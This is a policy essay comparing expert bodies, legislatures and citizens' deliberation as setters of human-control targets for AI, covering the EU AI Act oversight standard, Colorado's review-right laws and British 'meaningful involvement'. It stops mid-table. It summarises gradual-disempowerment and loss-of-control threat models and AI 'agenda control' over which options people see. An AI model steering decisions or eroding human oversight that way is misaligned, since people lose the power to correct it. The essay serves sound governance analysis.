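# Who should set targets for human control over AI: expert bodies, legislatures or citizens' assemblies

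## What a human-control target is, and what its setter has to decide

A human-control target is a stated level of human say over a class of decisions, which a society aims to keep or reach as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over more of the work. Even a modest rule counts, such as requiring a doctor to approve every prescription an AI system drafts, or requiring officials to decide at least nine in ten asylum claims themselves. The target's setter is the body that decides on the level. It might be a committee of engineers, a parliament or a group of citizens picked by lottery, and it need not be the body that later measures compliance or punishes breaches.

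*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the worry behind such targets. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any single takeover. In its account, these systems now serve people fairly well because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human workers, officials and soldiers. If AI removes that dependence, people's ability to steer weakens too. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. Competition pushes each firm and ministry to delegate more to AI, and a loss of human influence in one system spreads to the others, since economic power brings political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in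 a permanent loss of control, or even human extinction.

This argument is based on mechanisms, and nobody has observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. But the case for a target does not depend on the catastrophic ending, because someone who finds extinction far-fetched may still care whether a person can overturn a machine's refusal.

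A target is a level of human control to aim for, while a historical baseline is a record of how much control people had at some past date. Kulveit and colleagues supply a good candidate for a baseline, the share of US national income that goes to pay for labour, which has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A fall to 40% would be evidence that people had lost economic influence, but it would not show that 60% was the right figure, or that 50% with generous redistribution would be worse. Nor is more human control always better. An American bank manager in 1960 decided on loans in person and could turn a woman down for being unmarried, and few people would want that arrangement back. An index is not a target either. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, for instance, proposes a compound measure of the power that AI gives to different actors, but however good the measure is, somebody still has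 to decide what score to aim for.

### Five choices inside one rule

When an automated system refuses someone a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, a right to human review entitles them to have a person with the power to change the result look at the case again. Colorado's legislature, among others, has passed a law on this kind of review. Anyone drafting such a right has to settle at least five things.

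One choice is which decisions the right covers. It might cover only loans the bank refuses, or also loans it grants at a very high interest rate. The choice is harder in hiring, where a system might rank a thousand applicants and show a recruiter the top twenty. The recruiter decides on those twenty, and no person decides on the other 980. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls this mechanism "agenda control", in which the AI shapes which options people see without casting a vote. A right that covered only a machine's final decisions would not cover this.

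Some writers settle coverage by sorting decisions by risk. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes three tiers. AI may act alone on routine work such as data entry. In medium-risk cases such as content moderation, it may propose decisions under compulsory human supervision. In high-stakes cases such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons, it may only support a human who decides. The examples don't include jobs, loans or benefits, so a setter would have to assign those to a tier. Lenders and the families they turn down are likely to disagree about where loans belong, since lenders will be inclined to see them as a routine, high-volume task.

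The setter also has to decide what counts as human control. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations with AI systems, uses a five-step scale from Shao and colleagues (2025). At the bottom step, the AI handles the task entirely on its own. The next three steps are minimal human input, equal partnership, and tasks in which the AI needs human input to succeed. At the top step, the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. The scale suits the study of work, but it would be a risky legal standard because it grades tasks by how much help the AI needs. As lending software improved, loan decisions would move to the bottom step even if nobody had decided that people should give up their say in them.

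A definition in terms of power avoids that. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a public statement of March 2026, asks that people have "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". People can have the authority without the capacity. For example, a reviewer may be allowed to reverse any refusal but get only ninety seconds per file and never see the system's reasons. A forum discussion titled *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* lists this "rubber-stamping" among the signs that people have lost power, and Boudreaux suggests measures that might expose it, including how often people override the AI and how much time they have to decide.

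An override rate of 1%, though, may mean that the system is nearly always right or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Finding out which would require giving them cases with known errors. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes where inattention could lead. In its scenario, set around 2049, formal channels for objection survive but almost no objection succeeds, and the channels make it easier for institutions to justify delegating even more. The scenario is speculation, not evidence, but a setter can guard against the failure it describes by defining review by what reviewers can actually change.

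The level is a separate choice. A person might review every refusal, a random one in twenty, or only those where the applicant asks. Review on request is open to every refused applicant, but it may lead to few reviews if few applicants know about it.

The setter also has to decide what to exempt and how much to give up for human control. Kulveit and colleagues concede that compulsory oversight often means giving up something of value, and add that the more a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. A lender might get round a review requirement by having a clerk click "confirm" on each refusal so that the decision no longer counts as automated. A setter can exempt small lenders or small loans to keep costs down, but each exemption leaves some people without a review.

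Last, the setter must decide when to review the rule, because both the software and the people who check it change. Boudreaux warns that people who have depended on AI for long enough may lack the skill to take back control, in which case a review ten years away could come too late.

### Where fact stops and value starts

Evidence can settle only part of each of the five choices. For the right to human review, the split is roughly as follows.

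| Choice | Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How many refusals do the systems issue, and what happens to the people afterwards? | Does losing a loan matter as much as losing a benefit? |
| Meaning of control | How long do reviewers spend on a file, and how often do they change the result? | Do people deserve a hearing even if the result stays the same? |
| Level | How many wrong refusals does review catch? | How many wrong refusals are tolerable? |
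| Exceptions and costs | What does a review cost, and who ends up paying? | Who ought to pay, and how much? |
| Review date | How fast do the software and the reviewers' skills change? | How long is it acceptable to live with an outdated rule? |

In practice the columns run together, and the level shows why. Take a lender whose system issues 1,000 refusals (the numbers are invented). Fifty of these applicants would have repaid. Human reviewers go through all 1,000 files and rescue thirty of the fifty, but they also reverse twenty refusals that the system got right. Let *a* be the harm of a wrongful refusal, *b* the harm of a bad loan and *c* the cost of one review. Reviewing every refusal then does more good than harm if

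30*a* > 20*b* + 1,000*c*.

A study could estimate the thirty rescues, the twenty bad loans and the price of a reviewer's time, but not the relative weight of *a* and *b*. Two setters could therefore read the same study correctly and write opposite rules. If the two harms are equally bad, review is worthwhile when a wrongful refusal is more than 100 times as bad as the cost of one review. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a bad loan, the threshold falls to 50 times. If a bad loan is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, review does net harm even when it costs nothing, because the twenty bad loans outweigh the thirty rescues.

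The facts are also less certain than the example suggests. A lender seldom learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. A tribunal can at least check a refusal of benefits against a legal entitlement. In hiring, there may be no fact about who was the best candidate, so somebody has to choose what counts as an error before anyone can count errors. The inequality also includes only one benefit of review, which is catching mistakes. People who think a person deserves an answer from another person will want review even where it catches none.

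The choice of setter matters because whoever fixes an acceptable error rate also takes a position, perhaps without noticing, on how much worse one harm is than another. Specialists have a strong claim to estimate the numbers, but no special claim to make that judgement.

### Has anyone set a target for a whole society?

Existing human-review rules cover single decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a benefit. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux worries that thousands or millions of delegations, each of them sensible, could together leave no human really deciding anything. This could happen even if every office involved followed its own review rule.

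The closest thing to a proposal for a wider target comes from Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They borrow the idea of a decisive coalition from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members whose agreement settles the outcome. One could use it, for example, on a board of five that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a case, so there are ten smallest decisive coalitions. If AI systems hold two of the seats, each of the ten still includes a person, but if they hold three, one of the ten consists only of machines and the board can act without any human's agreement.

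Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains, including democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They leave the level to those policymakers. On the board of five, requiring at least one human in every decisive coalition would permit two AI seats, while requiring at least two would permit only one. They also suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, could include the make-up of coalitions in its assessments of AI risk. The agency would then measure human presence, but who sets the minimum would remain open.

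*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by 313 organisations and more than 900 individuals, has the broader ambition. It states that "Humanity must remain in control" but doesn't specify a level of control, a way to measure it or a date for achieving it.

Governments have set numerical targets and deadlines for the use of AI rather than for human control over it. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026) reported a United Arab Emirates cabinet plan to deliver half of government services through AI agents, programs that pursue goals with limited supervision. In China, the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) call for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* found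 no guidance on how to measure this.

Neither figure can be inverted to give a target for human control. A finance executive in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* thought the 50% achievable if "AI-assisted" services count, and expected fully autonomous decisions in complex areas to remain rare. If they do count, an office where software drafts letters and an official decides would count the same as one where the software decides, so the government could reach 50% with almost any amount of human control.

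No government or international body appears to have adopted a target for human influence over a whole society. This may be partly because such influence is hard to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity, unlike a company or an army, has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and describes control at that scale as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. That capacity would be hard to express as a percentage. Evidence about who should set such a target therefore has to come from rules on single decisions and from targets in other fields of policy, and it may not apply to a whole society.

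### Three routes and three tests

Under the expert route, a standards body or a regulator with powers from the legislature sets the level of human control. Standards bodies are usually private organisations whose committees write technical specifications by consensus and vote. Under the legislative route, elected representatives write the level into statute. Under the citizens' assembly route, organisers choose members by lottery to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations.

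One way to compare these bodies is by their legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide for others, and philosophers disagree about what confers it. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a body has that right. A body can have one without the other. Public support for a policy is separate from both. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 80% of 1,004 likely US voters preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, to fast and lightly regulated AI. The result doesn't show whom those voters would trust to set the limits.

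Another test is resistance to capture, which happens when a regulated industry, by its own efforts, consistently steers a rule-maker away from the public interest and towards the industry's. It would be capture if lenders repeatedly pressed a committee until "human review" meant a clerk clicking a button. A single lost vote is not capture, nor is an industry supplying facts that only it has. The definition depends on a view of the public interest, so people who weigh *a* and *b* differently may also disagree about whether capture has happened.

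The remaining test is the ability to revise a target. One can gauge this by the revision lag, the time from the event that makes a target out of date to the day its replacement takes effect. If new lending software made the reviewers useless in January 2027 and a better rule took effect in July 2029, the lag would be two and a half years. A short lag helps when the rule needs tightening, but it also gives lenders who want a looser rule more frequent chances to get one.

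## How standards bodies and regulators set a level

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including many that firms use to screen job applicants or score borrowers. It does not specify how many of a system's decisions a person has to review, or how closely. The EU expects a European standard, which private organisations are writing, to supply much of the detail. Other laws give this kind of task to a public regulator. In both cases elected politicians state a purpose and experts turn it into something a firm can follow, so the experts' discretion depends largely on how much the politicians have already decided.

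### From a request to the Official Journal

Since 1985 the EU has tended to write only "essential requirements" into its product laws and leave the technical detail to standards, according to a February 2026 reply from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to the EU's ombudsman. The Commission begins by sending a request to a recognised standards organisation. It sent its first request on AI in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. In its regulation on standardisation, the European Union (2012) advised that laws should define such requirements precisely so that standards bodies do not misread them, but "effective" oversight is hard to define that precisely.

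Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended its plenary meeting in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Experts join through their national standards body. The Commission considers the mix of experts fair, but campaigners disagree. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote.

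Before a draft leaves the committee, the chair has to judge whether there is consensus. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". A trade union that thought the draft gave reviewers too little time per file could delay it, if the chair counted the union as an important interest. But the national members can send a disputed text forward by majority, with the opposition on record, under the internal rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026).

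The draft then goes to a twelve-week public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that anyone in a member country can comment, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. The German edition of the oversight draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October and copies priced from €105.20.

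National bodies vote on the draft during the enquiry. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the same draft, lists CEN as its source, so CEN's thresholds should apply. At least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all voting countries. For example, if thirty countries voted, seventeen yes votes would meet the first threshold, but the draft would fail if those seventeen countries had only 60% of the population. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a separate count of "Blue-type" members, broadly the bodies from inside the European Economic Area. If the two counts still give different results after discussion, the Blue-type members decide.

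An eight-week formal vote normally follows the enquiry, and after that the text can hardly change. CEN and CENELEC may skip this vote if the enquiry vote was positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes. In October 2025, with the AI standards running late, they adopted a temporary measure that lets a standard skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leaves the comments for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If CEN applies this measure to the oversight draft, a citizen's comment about a flaw could change only the second edition, and firms would rely on the first in the meantime.

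A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission assesses it. The Commission checks, among other things, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. It also checks that requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not a firm's competence or resources. This criterion fits human oversight badly, because oversight can depend on whether a bank has enough staff for a loan officer to read the file before deciding, as well as on product features such as a stop button.

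If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, which creates the presumption of conformity. If a firm's loan-scoring software follows the cited standard on oversight, for example, authorities must presume that it meets the Act's oversight requirement unless they can prove otherwise. The firm could comply another way, but it would lose that protection. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

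As of February 2026, the European Commission had not cited any standard under the AI Act. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed a quality management standard as published and the human oversight standard as still under development. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, had already issued its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) for use until the standards arrive.

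### What the oversight draft leaves to the firm

*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises what Article 14 of the AI Act already requires. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider, which develops the system, builds in some of the oversight measures, and the deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, carries out the rest. The level of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

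The draft standard turns this list into functions and procedures. The table of contents that DIN published lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving the system to a safe state. It groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover reaction times, overload, and testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

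The most specific part covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The Act itself requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The draft adds clauses on blocking unreviewed matches and keeping the reviewers independent.

No heading in the draft sets a comparable number for loans, jobs or benefits. The draft is not specific to any sector, and its headings suggest that firms identify their own risk scenarios, then choose and document their measures. One provider might decide that a monthly check on a sample of past refusals is enough, while a competitor builds its software so that a person looks at every refusal before it is sent. Whether both would conform depends on the detailed wording. But the structure seems to leave firms largely free to set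 the level through their own risk assessments, and to judge how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a bad loan.

### Are private bodies making law?

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the complaint that private organisations are in effect legislating. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective stone in a building, an Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. It also relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Commission had refused to give two non-profit organisations copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must have free access to the law. The EU can still use private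 standards, but the rulings make it difficult to call those standards mere technical advice.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 about secrecy around JTC 21. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter opening an inquiry, the European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems. The Ombudsman added that following a standard can in practice be the only way for a firm to show compliance.

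The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the rulings don't cover drafts and minutes. It defended the committee's make-up by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical and industrial expertise, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude the firms that build AI systems. It added that it controls both the request for a standard and the citation. It had already judged one international standard on AI management unsuitable for the Act, partly because it rested on a different concept of risk.

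This did not fully satisfy the Ombudsman. In a second letter in April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman noted that the Court had taken no position on access to papers from the drafting stage, and asked for a meeting with Commission officials before 16 June.

The argument from competence works well for much of the draft, since few citizens could specify how a system should reach a safe state or design a test for automation bias. It is weaker for the level of review. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as that content complies with the law, and a wide range of levels would comply with a law that requires effective oversight. The consensus rules don't solve this problem either, because they only help interests that are represented.

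The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, tries to limit by subject what standards can cover. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* says standards must remain technical tools and must not interfere with workers' rights or working conditions. But a limit on how many files a reviewer handles per hour is both a technical safeguard and a working condition.

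### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Economists have dealt with a similar problem in central banking. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994) distinguished goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank with goal independence chooses its own target, such as 2% inflation. If it has only instrument independence, elected politicians set the target and the bank chooses the interest rate it expects will meet it. Debelle and Fischer favoured instrument independence alone. Britain has worked this way since 1997, with the government setting the inflation target and the Bank of England setting the rate.

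For human review, a goal might be that no more than one wrongful refusal in a hundred goes uncorrected. The means would include the share of files that people review and the time they spend on each. If the law states no such goal, whoever picks the share of files also picks the goal.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions for delegating power to unelected bodies. He argues that a legislature should insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if it can specify the goal, society's preferences about that goal are reasonably stable, and politicians would otherwise struggle to stay committed to it. There should also be good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and outside experts should be available to judge them. The agency should not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.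 Tucker also wants the legislature to specify who decides and by what procedure, require enough openness to hold the agency to account, and settle in advance what happens in an emergency.

Human control over AI meets only some of Tucker's conditions for delegation. One reason to delegate is that politicians might well relax a review requirement whenever businesses complained about the cost. But public preferences about AI are probably not stable yet, and no instrument for keeping people in control has a track record close to that of the interest rate in monetary policy. Weighing lenders' costs against the harm of wrongly refusing borrowers is also plainly a choice about who gains and who loses. Tucker's conditions would allow a regulator to work out how to reach a stated level of review, but they count against letting it choose the level.

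### A number for clean air

US air-quality standards show how an agency can choose a number when the legislature has set only a general goal. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA staff assemble the evidence, and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which has seven outside members, reviews it and gives advice. The head of the EPA then proposes a level, invites public comment and makes the decision, and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice. The EPA must review the standards at least every five years.

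The annual limit for fine particles started at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 and fell to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Before the last change, the committee's members agreed that 12 did not protect people well enough. Most favoured a new level between 8 and 10, while a minority favoured one between 10 and 11, although they all had the same studies. Researchers have not found a level of fine particles below which the harm stops. They can estimate how many more people would die at 11 than at 9, but that estimate does not determine how many deaths are acceptable.

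Industry groups argued that the Constitution did not allow Congress to give the EPA such an open choice. A federal appeals court largely agreed in 1999, because it saw no clear principle behind the EPA's choice of one number over another. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the delegation. It read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and held that this was enough guidance and that Congress did not have to say how much harm was too much. The Court also held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when setting the level, though states can consider costs when deciding how to meet it.

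A similar statute on human review would make a regulator require as much review as applicants need for their protection, regardless of reviewers' wages. In the invented example of 1,000 refusals, the regulator would ignore the cost of reviews, so reviewing every refusal would be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal was more than two-thirds as bad as a bad loan. The regulator would still have to decide whether it was. It would also have no agreed unit for measuring human control, whereas the EPA can use monitors to measure particles in the air.

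Even for air, the procedure has not kept politics from affecting the limit. In November 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit of 9 it had adopted the year before, arguing that the review behind the limit had not been thorough enough.

### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as a refused loan, the firm must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a person's involvement counts as meaningful. Parliament did not fully define "meaningful". It required anyone applying the term to consider how far profiling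 produced the decision, and it let ministers specify in regulations, with Parliament's approval, what does and does not count.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had described the test in its AI guidance before the Act passed. Reviewers must take an active part, not just make a token gesture. They must consider all the available data, weigh the system's recommendation, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

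The guidance describes the quality of a review but sets no override rate or minimum time per file, so firms must judge whether a three-minute check is meaningful. A regulator that named a figure would be deciding which applicants the rules protect, as well as how firms should review files. If it accepted three minutes, every decision that got a three-minute check would lose the safeguards for automated decisions, and applicants who wanted a fuller hearing could no longer insist on one under these rules.

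### What a call for comments adds

Regulators often publish a proposal and invite comments before they decide, and this is the main way for people outside the usual circle of experts to take part. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how this worked in three consultations on AI: an American one on models whose internal parameters anyone can download, an Australian one on a discussion paper about responsible AI, and a Colombian one on a draft roadmap for ethical AI. Aaronson and Moreno grouped the respondents by how they described themselves, and looked at how officials publicised the call, what background material they provided, and what they did with the answers.

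| | Open for comment | Responses | Largest group | What officials did with the comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Individuals, 74% | Mentioned the consultation in the final report without showing its influence |
| Australia | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510, of which 447 public | Individuals, 36% of the public ones | Published a response linking comments to planned measures |
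| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Academics, 57.5% | Issued the final roadmap six days later, with the draft's structure and content intact |

The American consultation drew about one response per million inhabitants. Officials there asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry did not attach the draft to its call for comments, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. Australia made the most effort, holding roundtables and a virtual town hall that 345 people attended.

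Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was responsive, because none really changed its policies in light of the comments. This seems a little harsh on Australia, where officials attributed the creation of a temporary expert group to respondents' requests. The study also cannot show what the officials would have done without any comments.

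A consultation that aims to gather facts and arguments can work with few responses, because a single comment can expose an error that everyone else has missed. Low numbers become a problem if officials treat the comments as a guide to what the public would accept. None of the three consultations aimed to set a level of human control. A regulator that used the same method to set one would hear mostly from people with a professional stake or a strong prior interest, and from few people who had been refused a loan by an automated system.

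### Private verifiers in California

California brought private verifiers into the expert route in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, gave verifiers wide discretion. Legislators later amended the bill, so the law may differ in its details. Under the 2025 design, a private body would apply to the state for designation and submit a plan for assessing AI systems, including what it would accept as adequate mitigation of their risks. The verifier would thus propose a level of safety, which the state would approve or reject. Developers could volunteer for certification under an approved plan, and a certificate would help them defend themselves in court if their system later caused harm. If the state approved two plans with different levels, developers could choose between them.

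The 2025 version of AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, gave the public a way to report misconduct, and restricted auditors from taking jobs with firms they had recently audited. Such rules on conduct can make auditors more independent, but they do not set the standard auditors should apply. If a law required only "effective human oversight", an auditor would have to decide what that meant before checking whether a lender had it.

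## How legislatures write human control into law

A firm need not follow a European standard if it can satisfy the AI Act another way, but a statute can remove that choice. It can give a refused applicant a right that every lender must honour, forbid a kind of decision outright, or set a number that applies regardless of a firm's own risk assessment. It can also settle who bears the cost, a choice of the sort Tucker wants to keep away from unelected bodies. Legislators often hold back from using these powers and instead agree on a word such as "meaningful" or "reasonable", which somebody else later has to interpret.

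### Two reviewers and a ban

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires that at least two people separately confirm a remote biometric match, and each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. This two-person minimum is one of the few numbers in any law on human control.

The word "separately" matters as much as the number of reviewers. If two reviewers each wrongly confirm one false match in ten and judge independently, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer copies the first one's answer, the pair will still confirm one in ten. Real pairs probably fall in between, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistakes.

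The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force needs legislators to grant it this exemption. These authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use such systems and can detain a person on a false match, so the rule may be weakest where a mistake does the most harm. The EU has also postponed this requirement and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

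In September 2026, California banned employers from firing workers on the decision of an AI system alone, less than a year after Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier attempt. Unlike a right to review, which helps only workers who know about it and ask, a ban also protects those who never learn that software was involved. The word "alone" is a problem, though, because a manager who glances at the software's recommendation and signs the dismissal letter has taken some part in the decision. Unless legislators or courts spell out what the manager has to do, a ban of this kind requires almost no human control. Britain's Parliament faced the same problem when it wrote "meaningful human involvement" into law.

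### Colorado's first right of appeal

Colorado is the fullest example of the legislative route because a single right to human review went through two acts, a task force, a working group and a regulator there between 2024 and 2026, and was one of the topics in a deliberative poll.

The legislature passed the first act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home. Companies using these systems had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess the systems' impact. Someone who received an adverse decision could appeal, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". A company could refuse an appeal that was not in the person's best interest, for instance because a delay might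 endanger their life.

This right was broad, because having a person read a loan file is nearly always technically feasible, even if it is expensive. In the invented example of the lender with 1,000 refusals, the calculation would therefore have excluded the cost of a review, *c*, much as the EPA excludes the cost of compliance when it sets a limit for fine particles. But the act did not define human review, so a lender could have argued that a clerk who spent a minute on the file had reviewed it.

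Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. He asked legislators to simplify it before it took effect in February 2026. In early 2025, a task force that included legislators, businesses and consumer advocates reported that it could agree on only a few fairly minor changes and remained divided over the main duties.

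Attempts to amend the act then failed in the 2025 session. One draft, headed *A Bill for an Act*, would have removed the right to appeal time-limited decisions, among others. There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because a review that ends a month after a job must be filled will not get the applicant the job, and holding the job open would hurt whoever was chosen. But many decisions about jobs and rented homes have deadlines, so the exemption could have excluded a large share of the cases in which people most wanted a review.

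Polis called a special session in August 2025, partly to deal with the AI act. Negotiations collapsed, and legislators passed only a postponement, SB 25B-004, which moved the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* stressed that the core of the law had survived, including the right of appeal. But the delay gave everyone who wanted a different law another legislative session to try to change it.

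### A poll that lawmakers do not seem to have used

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on the proposals in the Colorado act. A deliberative poll surveys a sample of the public before and after briefing and discussion. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants are not asked to agree on recommendations. According to the lab's page, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, and were compared with control groups of 273 and 67 who did not deliberate. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build and use predictive systems.

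The national sample was large enough to be useful, but the Colorado sample was small. If the groups were simple random samples, a result from the 52 people in Colorado would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A difference between the Colorado participants and their control group would have to be about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance, compared with about 9 points for the national groups. Asking the same people before and after the discussion would make changes of mind easier to detect. Even so, Colorado legislators could not have learned much from their state's sample about an evenly divided question, such as whether a company should be able to refuse a review because of its cost.

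No Colorado legislator appears to have cited the poll in the debate on the replacement act. In December 2025 the lab co-hosted a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI, which two members of Congress attended. The Hoover Institution, another host, published an account of the day that does not mention the Colorado poll.

The poll's timing made its results harder to use. The poll was about an act that legislators were already trying to rewrite, and a different group was about to take over the rewriting. If the organisers had first agreed with legislators on which questions were still open, the participants could have discussed the limits on human review that the new bill would contain.

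### The working group and the second act

In October 2025, the month of the poll, Polis convened a working group to write a new framework. Colorado Politics' *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025) quoted his reasoning: "Without elected officials in the room, we’re asking those who know this issue best". The Denver Gazette (2025) listed several ideas, including tying the right of appeal to the attorney general's power to investigate discrimination. Under that rule, an applicant might have been unable to appeal a plain mistake, such as being confused with somebody else.

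The group included consumer advocates as well as businesses, and met for about five months. In March 2026 it unanimously backed a framework, Government Technology reported. The framework kept a right to human review but limited it to what was "commercially reasonable". *From pause to progress* (Saunders and Furman, 2026), an opinion piece by the heads of two Colorado business associations, presented the result as a vindication of the delay they had asked for. Unlike the task force, the group got people who had disagreed for two years to endorse one text. But the unanimous vote shows only that the members could accept the compromise, and nobody had chosen them to represent the applicants whom automated systems turn down.

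Legislators still had to pass the law, and they did so quickly. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows that sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May. The Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, both by wide margins, and Polis signed it on 14 May. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, one of the sponsors said the bill reflected "years of work". That is fair, since many legislators had argued over these questions since 2024, but they had only about a week to debate this text in public.

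The new act repealed the old one before it took effect. It dropped the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, though existing laws against discrimination still apply. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated tools in important decisions, explain adverse results within 30 days, let people correct wrong data, and offer human review. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

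### How the right to human review changed

The two acts differ on when a person can get a review and also on what a review is.

| Stage | What a refused applicant could ask for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
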